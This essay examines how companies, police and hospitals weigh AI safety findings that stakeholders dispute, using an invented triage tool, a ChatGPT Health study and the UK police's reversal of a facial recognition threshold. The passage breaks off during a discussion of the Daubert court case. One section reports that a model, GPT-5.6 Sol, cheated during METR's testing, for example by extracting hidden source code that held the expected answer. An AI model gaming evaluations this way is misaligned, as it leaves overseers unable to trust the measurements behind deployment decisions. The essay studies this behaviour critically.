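# How institutions should treat AI safety findings that stakeholders reject

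## What does it mean to admit a safety finding into a deployment decision?

Companies, public bodies and outside researchers test AI systems for harm before and after release. Sometimes the results are bad, but the people who use, sell or run the system want to keep it as it is. Police forces took that position when they objected to a finding of bias in their facial recognition software. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update of its GPT-4o model that users in trials liked but some expert testers had doubts about. In such cases, somebody has to decide how much the bad result counts. They may have good reasons to go ahead, since tests can be wrong and a system that harms a few people may help many others, or poor ones, such as the cost of a change or attachment to a familiar tool. If they announce only that the system stays, outsiders can't tell which reasons prevailed,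 and the people who bear the harm often had no part in the decision.

### Findings, decisions and the people who make them

An *evaluation* is a planned test or study of an AI system's behavior or effects. A *finding* is a claim about the system that results from an evaluation, here usually that the system causes or risks harm. For example, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's health-advice tool, ChatGPT Health, 60 patient descriptions, each in 16 versions varying details such as the patient's race and sex, and collected 960 answers. Their best-known finding concerns triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. In 33 of 64 answers to emergency cases, the tool advised an appointment within 24 to 48 hours, although the physicians who set the standard thought the patient should be in an emergency department.

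It is useful to state a finding this exactly because the headline version, that the tool misses half of all emergencies, overstates it. The tool made 33 errors in 64 answers, but those answers came from four descriptions of two illnesses, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and 28 of the errors were on asthma. The tool made no such error in 128 answers on four textbook emergencies, including stroke.

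A *deployment decision* is a decision to release, keep, restrict, change or withdraw an AI system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses the term only for the act of release, but the definition here is broader because many disputes concern a system that is already running. The *status quo* is the running system with its current settings, or a release plan the institution has already adopted.

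*Stakeholders* are everyone with an interest in the decision: users, operators, staff, investors, customers, the public, and the people harmed. Their interests conflict, so "the stakeholders want to keep the system" nearly always means that some of them do. An *affected third party* is a person who bears the harm without having chosen to use the system, such as a patient whose hospital uses software to sort patients, but not someone who types symptoms into ChatGPT at home.

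To *admit* a finding is to put it before the decision-maker and require them to address it in their decision. They need not act on it, much as a court can admit a witness's statement and then disbelieve the witness.

At a company, the leadership normally makes the deployment decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The committee can also delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025). If the leadership rejected a recommendation and went ahead, that would be an *override*, a decision to proceed against what a finding, or the body that made it, recommends. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging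 Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a statement from November, still includes the advisory group and the board committee, but it says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

A public agency, such as a police force or a public hospital, decides about the systems it runs, while a regulator can decide for a whole industry. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. By contrast, developers of the most capable AI systems differ in how they apply risk thresholds.

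Evaluators are usually not the people who decide whether to release a model. They may be employees, academics or invited outsiders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal models and systems. This access helps the four organizations learn about the models, but OpenAI still decides what to release.

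### An invented hospital

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI triage tool that reads each new patient's notes and rates the patient as urgent or able to wait. The supplier never broke its test results down by patient group. After a year, the hospital's board asks a university team to evaluate the tool. The team randomly samples the records of patients who turned out to be seriously ill and counts the misses, meaning the patients the tool had rated as able to wait.

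| | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per year | 36,000 | 4,000 |
| Seriously ill, per 100 patients | 5 | 5 |
| Records of seriously ill patients that the team checked | 500 | 100 |
| Misses by the tool among those records | 50 | 20 |
| Misses by nurses working alone, before the tool, per 100 seriously ill patients | 15 | 15 |

The average wait has fallen from 60 minutes to 45 since the department began using the tool. Of its 200 staff, 160 want to keep the tool unchanged and 40 want to pause it; ten of the 200 belong to the minority group. Nobody has asked the patients. The university team recommends that the hospital switch the tool off until the supplier has corrected it. A less disruptive proposal is for a nurse to recheck every minority patient whom the tool rates as able to wait, which would take about four minutes per patient. The board will decide, but it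 had no *decision rule*, which is a statement of which results lead to which action, fixed before anyone knows the results.

### Five responses

The board can *exclude* the finding, which means keeping it from the people who decide or deciding as if it did not exist. An official who leaves the university's report out of the board papers excludes it, and so do board members who receive the report but never consider it. The board need not exclude even a worthless evaluation, because it can admit the evaluation and give it no weight, but then somebody has to explain why it is worthless.

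To *discount* a finding is to give it less weight because the evaluation is doubtful. How much doubt is enough? Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, offer a way of setting out the question. Let D be a decision, E the available evidence, and Conf(D | E) a number between 0 and 1 for how well the evidence warrants the decision. The institution takes D if and only if

Conf(D | E) > τ(D),

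where τ(D) is a threshold that it fixes in advance, and fixes higher where errors endanger lives. If the evidence falls short, the institution can gather more, defer the decision or add compensating controls. Srivastava and Sah prescribe no single method of measuring Conf, so the formula works better as a discipline than as a calculation.

A board that discounts a finding also decides, perhaps without noticing, which side has to prove its case. Suppose the hospital's evidence is middling. If withdrawing the tool requires strong evidence, the tool stays, but if keeping it requires strong evidence, the same findings may not justify keeping it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, contains some of each approach. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule that out, which puts the burden of proof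 on those who want to release the model. Yet it also reserves a "holistic judgment" on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that judgment takes into account how robust the evaluation is, which leaves room to discount a finding.

To *outweigh* a finding is to accept it as true and decide that other considerations matter more. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explicitly allows for this. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy, notes that Anthropic can signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and still proceed. If it reasons partly from marginal risk (roughly, what its own model adds to a danger that exists anyway), the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve its risk report. Anthropic adds that since April 2026 the trust can also ask for an external review of such reports.

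Older industries also have a principle for outweighing, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as "globally at least equivalent". Under it, a risk may be acceptable if the institution has reduced risk by at least as much elsewhere. The hospital's staff could appeal to this principle because the tool misses fewer seriously ill patients in the majority group than the nurses did. But put that way, the principle compares only totals, so an institution can meet it even when some people gain and others lose, as happens in the hospital.

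To *mitigate* is to keep the system and add something that reduces the harm, such as the nurse's second look. OpenAI commits in its governance framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures bring that risk down. The risk-management standards that Ziosi and colleagues review then require the institution to reassess the risk with the measure in place. If the hospital introduces the second look but never counts the misses afterwards, it does not know whether it has reduced the harm or merely accepted it.

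To *act* on a finding here means to let it change the deployment decision by delaying, restricting or withdrawing the system. OpenAI wrote in its November statement that it was holding back the model GPT‑6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Suppose the hospital's board publishes a single line: "We considered the evaluation." The line would be true if the members read the evaluation and judged that 100 records were too few to rely on, or if they believed every figure but thought the shorter waits more important. It would also be true if they kept the tool and ordered the nurses to look again, or if they switched the tool off. Of the five responses, only exclusion would make the line false, and a patient reading it could not tell whether the board had excluded the evaluation.

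The obvious remedy is for the institution to put its reasons in writing, which risk-management standards already call for. Some developers go further and prepare a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. That weakness is less serious for a finding that somebody has already made, because readers can look for the finding in the safety case and see how the institution dealt with it.

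### Four objections

People who want to keep a system tend to combine several objections to a safety finding. It helps to consider each objection separately, because answering one does not answer the others.

An objection that a finding is false calls for more evidence. For example, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared patients by race and found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of the case for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The true difference could be anywhere from about 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them. The data therefore don't show whether the tool is biased or fair.

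More performance data of the same kind will not always make a deployment decision easier to defend. Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced it by random allocation, which allows a comparison with earlier practice, and logged every case in which a clinician disagreed with it. The other has only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend its decision to deploy, although the system performs equally well in both.

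When stakeholders object that a finding is true but irrelevant to real use, the remedy is a better test. OpenAI raised this objection to the triage study. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson argued that the company had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, whereas the researchers had asked for one recommendation from one message. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports the same complaint and OpenAI's reply to a different study, in which volunteers talked to chatbots about made-up medical scenarios and chose the right next step only 43% of the time. OpenAI said that study had used an older version and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. That objection calls for repeating the study on the current version.

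The general worry has support outside the companies. Tests before deployment do not always predict behaviour in the real world, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international expert review. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that the usual focus on what models can do leaves organisations without evidence of what happens once people adapt to a system or rely on it too much. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes studies for those who decide on deployment, which would track whether people notice a false answer, believe it, correct it or pass it on.

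Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran a different test on six general-purpose models, though not on ChatGPT Health itself. Their early results supported OpenAI's side. On one asthma case, GPT-5.2 gave the right answer in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. They then tested versions of the original study's 60 descriptions that had been rewritten in ordinary patient language and checked by a clinician. On the four emergency descriptions, the models did worse in free text, rating the case too low in 50% of answers, compared with 17% under the original format. But all of those free-text errors were advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as less than an emergency.

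The test format therefore matters a great deal, in both directions, and neither side can cite the result as support. This second test also left out the back-and-forth conversation that OpenAI says it designed the product for. Ramaswamy and colleagues would add that real patients leave symptoms out, so the product could perform worse in real use than it did on their tidy descriptions. Showing that a test differs from real use does not show whether the test makes the product look better or worse than it is.

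**The finding is true but the benefit is worth it.** This position depends on a value judgement. Robert Wachter, a doctor whom Riddle interviewed, encourages patients to use chatbots despite the concerns about accuracy, because care is expensive and hard to get and the advice is "substantially better than nothing". Part of his argument is a factual claim about the alternatives, which researchers can check. The rest is a judgement about how much harm to accept for how much help, and on whose behalf, which a larger sample would not settle. A nurse in the hospital who accepts all the figures and still prefers the tool is not mistaken about the evidence.

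**The evaluator has no right to decide.** This objection is about authority, and the institution's rules or the law settle it. It is often a strong objection to a recommendation, but it doesn't change the findings behind it. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that consumer health tools should not be widely released until, at a minimum, their safety in emergencies has been demonstrated to outsiders. A reader can accept all their counts and still deny that the choice is theirs to make. Likewise, the hospital's board may tell the university team that the team does not run the emergency department, but the board must still answer for 20 misses in 100 records. The question of authority also applies to the 160 staff who want to keep the tool. Their vote is evidence of what they want, but the hospital's rules determine whether it binds the board.

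## What happened when police forces objected to a finding of bias in facial recognition?

In autumn 2024, Britain's police chiefs faced a decision much like the hospital board's, about the software that searches for faces in the Police National Database (PND). All 43 forces in England and Wales share this intelligence system with the Scottish and Northern Irish police, the National Crime Agency and others. It contains about 19 million custody images, photographs of people the police have detained. Forces run about 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the interior ministry's account of the software's accuracy.

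A search starts with a *probe image*, a still picture of an unknown person, usually from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. Cognitec's software compares the probe with the stored photographs, gives each one a similarity score and returns a list of the closest. The police can set a *match threshold*, the minimum score a photograph needs to be listed. A lower threshold produces more suggestions, but more of them are wrong. A trained operator checks the list and sends any apparent match to the investigating officer. The police call this *retrospective* facial recognition because it happens after the event, whereas *live* systems scan people as they walk past a camera.

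### The threshold goes up and comes down again

In winter 2023 the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a British centre for measurement science, to test the software. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, to reconstruct what followed. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from NPL's review that the software was more likely to suggest the wrong people when the probe showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. Home Office tests in 2022 had already shown more false matches for women than for men.

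The NPCC ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads" and that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit". The NPCC reversed its order the following month.

A November 2026 report by the police inspectorate, HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), gives slightly different dates. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, an account of the report, the NPCC told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month. Both versions may be right, if the chiefs heard about the bias in September and about the new threshold two months later. Either way, the higher threshold lasted only weeks.

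The NPCC accepted NPL's finding and acted on it. It wrote that the higher threshold significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and gender, but also had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The council then decided that the lost leads outweighed the reduction in bias.

Few people outside the police and the Home Office could judge whether that was right, because for about a year they didn't know about it. In April 2025 HMICFRS urged forces to use facial recognition more, and the NPCC welcomed the advice (Biometric Update, *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*). The Home Office published NPL's results only on 4 December 2025, in a report dated October. In its summary, the department acknowledged that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups in its search results. It said that it had bought a new algorithm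 in response, and that the police had reissued their guidance and updated their equality assessments, as their legal duty to consider the effects on different groups requires. It didn't mention that the police had already tried a higher threshold and abandoned it, which the public learned from Wilding and Boffey the following week.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had not known about the bias either. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, issued on 5 December 2025, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said that her office had heard about it only the week before. She called this "disappointing", given how regularly the office dealt with the Home Office and police bodies. If the ICO had known in 2024, it could at least have asked the NPCC for its reasons while the threshold was still under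 discussion.

### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 people. The Metropolitan Police had recruited them in 2022 from its young cadets and through agencies for actors and extras. Each person had posed for custody-style photographs, smartphone and camera pictures, and selfies. The laboratory searched for these faces in a database of about 180,000 reference images, nearly all of them real custody photographs. The database contained equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women.

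NPL ran 3,513 searches in which the database held another photograph of the person in the probe. In a further 3,914 searches it left that person out, so that any match would be wrong. Two rates summarise the results. The *true positive identification rate* (TPIR) is

TPIR = searches that return the right person ÷ searches for people who are in the database,

and the *false positive identification rate* (FPIR) is

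FPIR = searches that return anybody at all ÷ searches for people who are not in the database.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so it is very good at ranking faces, at least with photographs like these. But without a threshold it also returns a list when the person sought has never been in custody, and then every face on the list belongs to somebody else. The figures below show NPL's rates at five thresholds as numbers per 1,000 searches. The groups refer to the person in the probe image.

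| Threshold | Right person found, per 1,000 searches for people in the database | Wrong person returned, per 1,000 searches for people not in it | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 | 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 99 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 | 24 | 186 | 237 | 385 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 | 116 | 437 | 510 | 716 |

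At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who is not in the database returns a wrong person about one time in ten, compared with about one in 2,500 for a White person. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match in the test but lost 71 correct matches per 1,000. The police could instead have chosen 0.85, which would have removed nine in ten false matches and lost only 16 correct ones per 1,000 compared with 0.8. At that setting, NPL found no statistically significant difference between groups in the remaining false matches.

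Wilding and Boffey report that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women at certain settings. That ratio is uncertain because NPL's rate for White people at the 0.8 setting has a standard error as large as the rate itself. This suggests that the rate is based on very few false matches, perhaps only one, and a different group of volunteers could easily have halved or doubled the ratio. It is much more certain that the rates differ. If the software treated the groups alike, a difference this large between White people and the others would occur in fewer than one test in a thousand.

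A high threshold also has an uneven effect on searches for people who are in the database. At 0.9, the software found 97.9% of the Asian people, 91.3% of the White people and 86.9% of the Black people. NPL points out that these differences don't hurt the person in the probe image, who goes unidentified. They may hurt the victim, though, because the crime is less likely to be solved.

The threshold the police use is secret, and the Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what it is. But the Home Office wrote in its summary that, at this threshold, over 99% of searches find the right person when that person is in the database. In NPL's test, only thresholds of about 0.8 or lower achieved that. If the police use a threshold below 0.8, the published rates that drew the most attention understate the problem. At 0.75, the test produced a false match in nearly a quarter of searches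 for Black people who were not in the database.

NPL also considered who would be falsely matched if police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them. White men account for 69% of the arrests NPL used, Asian men for 7% and Black women for 1%. At a threshold of 0.7, White men made up only 29% of the false matches at the top of the list, while Asian men made up 27% and Black women 9%. This analysis partly supports the forces' objection. When NPL assumed equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the false matches at the top of the list, so the laboratory concluded that the choice of people to search for can matter more than the bias in the algorithm. The extreme rate for Black women applies to a small number of searches, but their share of the false matches is still about nine times their share of the arrests.

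### Why the leads fell by three quarters

NPL's test and the forces' complaint seem to contradict each other. In the test, a threshold of 0.9 still found 92% of the right people, yet the forces lost three quarters of their returns. Let p be the share of searches in which the person sought is in the database. Leaving aside the searches that miss the right person but return a wrong one, the share of all searches that return something is

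R = p × TPIR + (1 − p) × FPIR.

If the police had raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 and NPL's rates held in practice, p would have to be about 55% for R to start at 56%, and R would then fall only to 51%, far above the actual 14%. If the police had started from 0.7, where the software makes many more false matches, p would be about 35% and R would fall to 32%, still more than double the actual figure. Real searches must therefore differ from the test in some way.

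The PND is much larger than the test database. Computer Weekly puts the number of searchable images at 16 million, about 90 times as many as in the test, and more faces mean more lookalikes. If every comparison had the same small, independent chance of a false match, an FPIR of 2.7% with 180,000 images would become about 91% with 16 million. The real rate can't have been that high, because false matches alone would then have pushed the returns far above 56%. Some faces have many lookalikes and others hardly any, and the PND doesn't contain equal numbers of each group as NPL's database did. Even so, the rate could be several times what NPL measured. In that case, most of the matches the forces lost were of the wrong people.

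The quality of the pictures points the other way. NPL's probes were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and none was a grainy CCTV still. A blurred picture of the right person gets a lower score, so a high threshold may throw out many correct matches that it would have kept in the test. NPL itself warns that police may have to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images. Scottish experience suggests that quality is a serious problem. In Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner blames poor custody images for the low yield of Police Scotland, which uses the same Cognitec version and got a potential match in only 2% of 4,006 searches in 2023–24. (That 2% and the 56% can hardly count the same thing. The Scottish figure may include only matches that an officer had confirmed.)

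Both explanations are probably partly true, and the balance between them matters. For every 1,000 searches, the higher threshold removed 420 returns. If one in ten of those contained the right person, the police lost 42 good leads and avoided 378 misleading ones. If nine in ten did, they lost 378 good leads, and the forces' complaint was very serious. According to Biometric Update, the inspectors found that the higher threshold reduced successful matches as well as false ones, so at least some of the lost returns were correct, but nobody has published how many.

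A few forces could easily have checked several hundred old searches to see how many of the candidates who scored between the two thresholds were later confirmed by the investigation. That would have taken longer than the few weeks the higher threshold lasted, but the police have now had two years. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software, credits the inspectorate with the newest figure in circulation, that 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. Even if that figure is accurate, it has the same defect as the older ones, because it counts how often the software suggested somebody and doesn't measure how often it was right.

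### The forces' case

The best argument for the lower threshold is that missing the right face can do much more harm than suggesting a wrong one. If the software suggests a wrong face, an operator looks at it and rejects it, which takes a moment. If it leaves out the right face, the investigation may never recover, and a violent offender may stay free. It therefore makes sense to accept many wrong suggestions to avoid missing the right face. NPL's own results support this up to a point, since the software ranked the right person first almost every time and the threshold only determined whether the operator saw the result.

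The forces could add that NPL tested an algorithm, not a police investigation. NPL explicitly left out whatever operators do to correct the bias. The Home Office says a trained operator and an investigating officer both examine every possible match and must look for other evidence before acting on it. By November 2025, according to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from a PND face search.

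Facial recognition also has benefits. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a study by South Wales Police in which identifications took about 14 days without the technology and typically minutes with it. It also describes the case of Craig Walters, who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Officers used facial recognition on CCTV images, including some from the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. He received a life sentence. In HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, inspectors call retrospective facial recognition a valuable and proportionate tool when police use it appropriately. They point out that it has spared many people from having their pictures circulated in media appeals.

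A person who accepts all of NPL's numbers could still reasonably find this case convincing. But it depends on officers rejecting nearly all the false matches when they check the results. If they don't, the bias will affect whose homes the police visit. False matches are also harder to reject than one might think, because the software has picked them out of millions of faces for their likeness to the suspect.

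### What the inspectors found

HMICFRS visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026. By then the Home Office had been assuring the public for months that established training and procedures protected people from the bias. The inspectors found that experienced investigators generally understood the technology's limits, but less experienced ones often did not. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence and that they had to make further inquiries before acting on it. In a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match, "which led to inappropriate investigative action". Biometric Update adds that the less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches.

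The Home Office surveyed 779 PND users, 13% of those eligible, and nearly two thirds could not remember any training on facial recognition in the past year. About a third of officers either wrongly believed that a match meets the legal standard for evidence of identification or weren't sure. People who responded may differ from those who didn't, so the exact proportions are doubtful. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a safeguard that supposedly works in every case.

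National rules also require forces to audit 1% of their searches, which should show whether officers check matches properly. According to the NPCC's own figures for England and Wales, reported by LBC, two forces had audited the required number and ten had audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 sent incomplete information or none. So 31 of 43 forces could not show that they had done these audits, the only routine check on the safeguard that justified the lower threshold.

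Patchy police records make the absence of reported wrongful arrests weaker evidence that the bias did no harm. A force can report such an arrest only if it notices the mistake and connects it with the search, and the police have not recorded either consistently. The inspectors "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance, gives the example of Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours after a wrongful arrest. His case shows that such mistakes happen, but not that the threshold contributed to his arrest. Preston, Lowe and colleagues wrote in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, on behalf of the police and crime commissioners, that the police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. The commissioners had no evidence of harm to individuals, but according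 to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, they thought this was "more by luck than design".

The forces also couldn't document the benefit they had weighed against the bias. Biometric Update quotes the inspectors' conclusion that forces "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from the technology, mostly because they didn't collect the necessary information. There may still have been improvements. The technology has caught dangerous people, and the inspectors suspected that some forces could get more out of it. But the 2024 reversal rested on a claim about how much the police would lose with a higher threshold. A handful of successful cases can't establish that, because the police might have found the same people, including Craig Walters, just as easily at 0.85.

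The ICO has responded mainly with discussions and audits. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, published in March 2026, it said that all forces should routinely test for bias and that it was in "ongoing dialogue" with the Home Office about the algorithm. By August it had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. The forces accepted 93 of them fully and the rest in part. Greater Manchester Police had no policy for searching the PND. The Home Office and the NPCC told the ICO that they were dealing with the bias through more training, oversight reports, equality assessments and a new algorithm, but they did not list a higher threshold. The ICO's November audit of the Metropolitan Police contained three urgent recommendations, all about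 retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

The new algorithm would make much of the dispute unnecessary if it works as well in practice as in the laboratory. The Home Office says police can use it at settings with no significant difference between groups, and it planned operational trials for early 2026. In November 2026, LBC reported that the trials were still going on. HMICFRS wants a national facial recognition system in place by December 2027. Police still use the old software, more than two years after the chiefs learned about its bias.

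### The people in the database

The NPCC had to weigh the interests of two groups that took no part in the discussion. Crime victims are harmed when the police miss a correct match, and the forces spoke up for them because solving crimes is the forces' job. People whose photographs are in the database are harmed by false matches, but they had nobody to speak for them. Most of these third parties have no way of knowing that the software has searched their faces.

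The police photograph people on arrest, and Wilding and Milmo, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, found that the images include large numbers of people who were never charged with a crime. HMICFRS also found photographs that forces could still search but should already have deleted under the existing rules. Some of the people at risk from the lower threshold should therefore not have been in the database.

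## When is an evaluation too weak to count?

People disputed how much the National Physical Laboratory's measurements of the police software mattered, but nobody seriously disputed the measurements themselves. In other cases the evaluators doubt their own result. In June 2026 METR, one of the outside organisations with access to OpenAI's models, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of a new model, GPT‑5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled human, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT‑5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends on how the evaluators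 score such attempts.

| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards the attempt) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares METR's evaluation of the model to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. METR considers none of its three estimates for the model a robust measurement. Their confidence intervals understate the uncertainty because each is calculated as if its own scoring method were correct.

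Whoever decides whether to release the model shouldn't just pick the figure they like. They also shouldn't discard the whole evaluation, because the cheating is itself a finding, however METR scores it. METR discounted its estimate and turned to other evidence. From the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, it concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones on software and research tasks, and so would not make fully automated AI research possible. That seems reasonable, although some of the evidence came from the company whose model was being tested.

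### Why it pays to look at weak evidence

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational person who decides alone never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence first. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. "Rational" here means that the person chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They also revise those probabilities by the standard rule when they learn something new. If a stands for the available acts, e for the possible results of a test and U for expected utility, then

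max over a of [ Σ P(e) × U(a | e) ] ≤ Σ P(e) × [ max over a of U(a | e) ].

On the left, the person picks one act and sticks to it whatever the result, while on the right they pick the best act for each result. The right side can't be smaller, because someone who has seen the result can still do what they would have done without it. It is larger if the result might change the best choice.

Take the invented hospital again, before the university team starts work. Suppose the board thinks there is a 10% chance that the triage tool is harmful. The team's test raises the alarm for 80% of harmful tools and, mistakenly, for 10% of harmless ones. Keeping a harmful tool costs 100 units, keeping a harmless one costs nothing, and withdrawing either kind costs 20. Out of 100 such tools, the test would give these results:

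| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| No alarm | 2 | 81 | 83 |

Without the test, the board expects to lose 10 by keeping the tool (10% of 100) and 20 by withdrawing it, so it keeps the tool. The two losses are equal when the chance of harm is 20%, so the board should withdraw the tool if the chance is higher than that. An alarm raises the chance to 8 in 17, or 47%, so the board should withdraw the tool. Without an alarm, the chance falls to 2 in 83, or about 2.4%, so the board should keep it. Over 100 cases with the test, the board loses 20 in each of the 17 cases with an alarm and 100 in each of the two cases where the test misses a harmful tool. The average loss is 5.4, compared with 10 without the test.

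Staff who want to keep the tool could truthfully tell the board that more than half of the alarms in this example are false. The board should still act on an alarm, because missing a harmful tool is five times as bad as withdrawing a tool.

A worse test is worth less. If it gave false alarms for 30% of harmless tools, the expected loss would be 9. With a false-alarm rate above about 36%, an alarm would no longer raise the chance of harm to 20%, so the board would keep the tool regardless and expect to lose 10, the same as with no test. Good's proof assumed that people learn the result for certain, but Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to uncertain information, such as a report the board only half trusts. When a single decider gets evidence for free, an evaluation's weakness is a reason to discount it, but not to exclude it.

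### When looking can do harm

Evaluations usually cost money, and the board in the example should pay at most 4.6 units for the test, the amount it expects to save. Waiting for the result can also use up the benefit. If the tool stays on during the evaluation and withdrawal still costs 20 at the end, even an alarm no longer justifies withdrawing the tool once about 57% of the harm has happened, because too little harm remains to prevent. If a company instead holds back a new model while it waits for results, its customers go without the model's benefits in the meantime. These are good reasons not to commission another study, but they don't justify ignoring a finished one.

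Selective reporting is more dangerous because it can leave a board that trusts the report worse off than one that never read it. Suppose a campaigner runs the hospital's test ten times, with independent errors, and passes on only an alarm. A harmless tool would produce at least one alarm in 65% of such series. If the board treated that alarm as the result of a single test, it would withdraw the tool far too often and expect to lose 13.7, compared with 10 if it ignored the report. A board that knew about the ten attempts would put the chance of harm at about 15% and keep the tool. Boards should therefore always ask how many tests the evaluators ran and what happened to the others. If a board can't find out, it should give the report much less weight, and perhaps none.

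Good's proof also assumes that the decision-maker has one consistent set of aims. Suppose the tool harms only minority patients, and consider a majority patient who cares only about their own treatment and would lose 20 units if the tool were withdrawn. The test gives this patient a 17% chance of that loss and no chance of a gain, so they would rationally prefer that nobody ran it. Staff who like the tool may feel the same way. This explains why people sometimes want to keep a sound finding from the decision-maker, but it gives the board no reason to agree, because the board is responsible for both groups. Whether the majority may accept the harm is a separate question.

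### How American courts screen experts

Courts do exclude weak evidence, and the leading American case on scientific experts is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). Two children with serious birth defects and their parents sued the maker of Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug that the mothers had taken during pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none of the studies had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on test-tube and animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and new analyses of the published human data. The lower courts refused to consider this evidence because the methods lacked "general acceptance" among scientists, a test from a 1923 case about an early lie detector. The appeals court also objected that the new analyses were unpublished and produced solely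 for the lawsuit.

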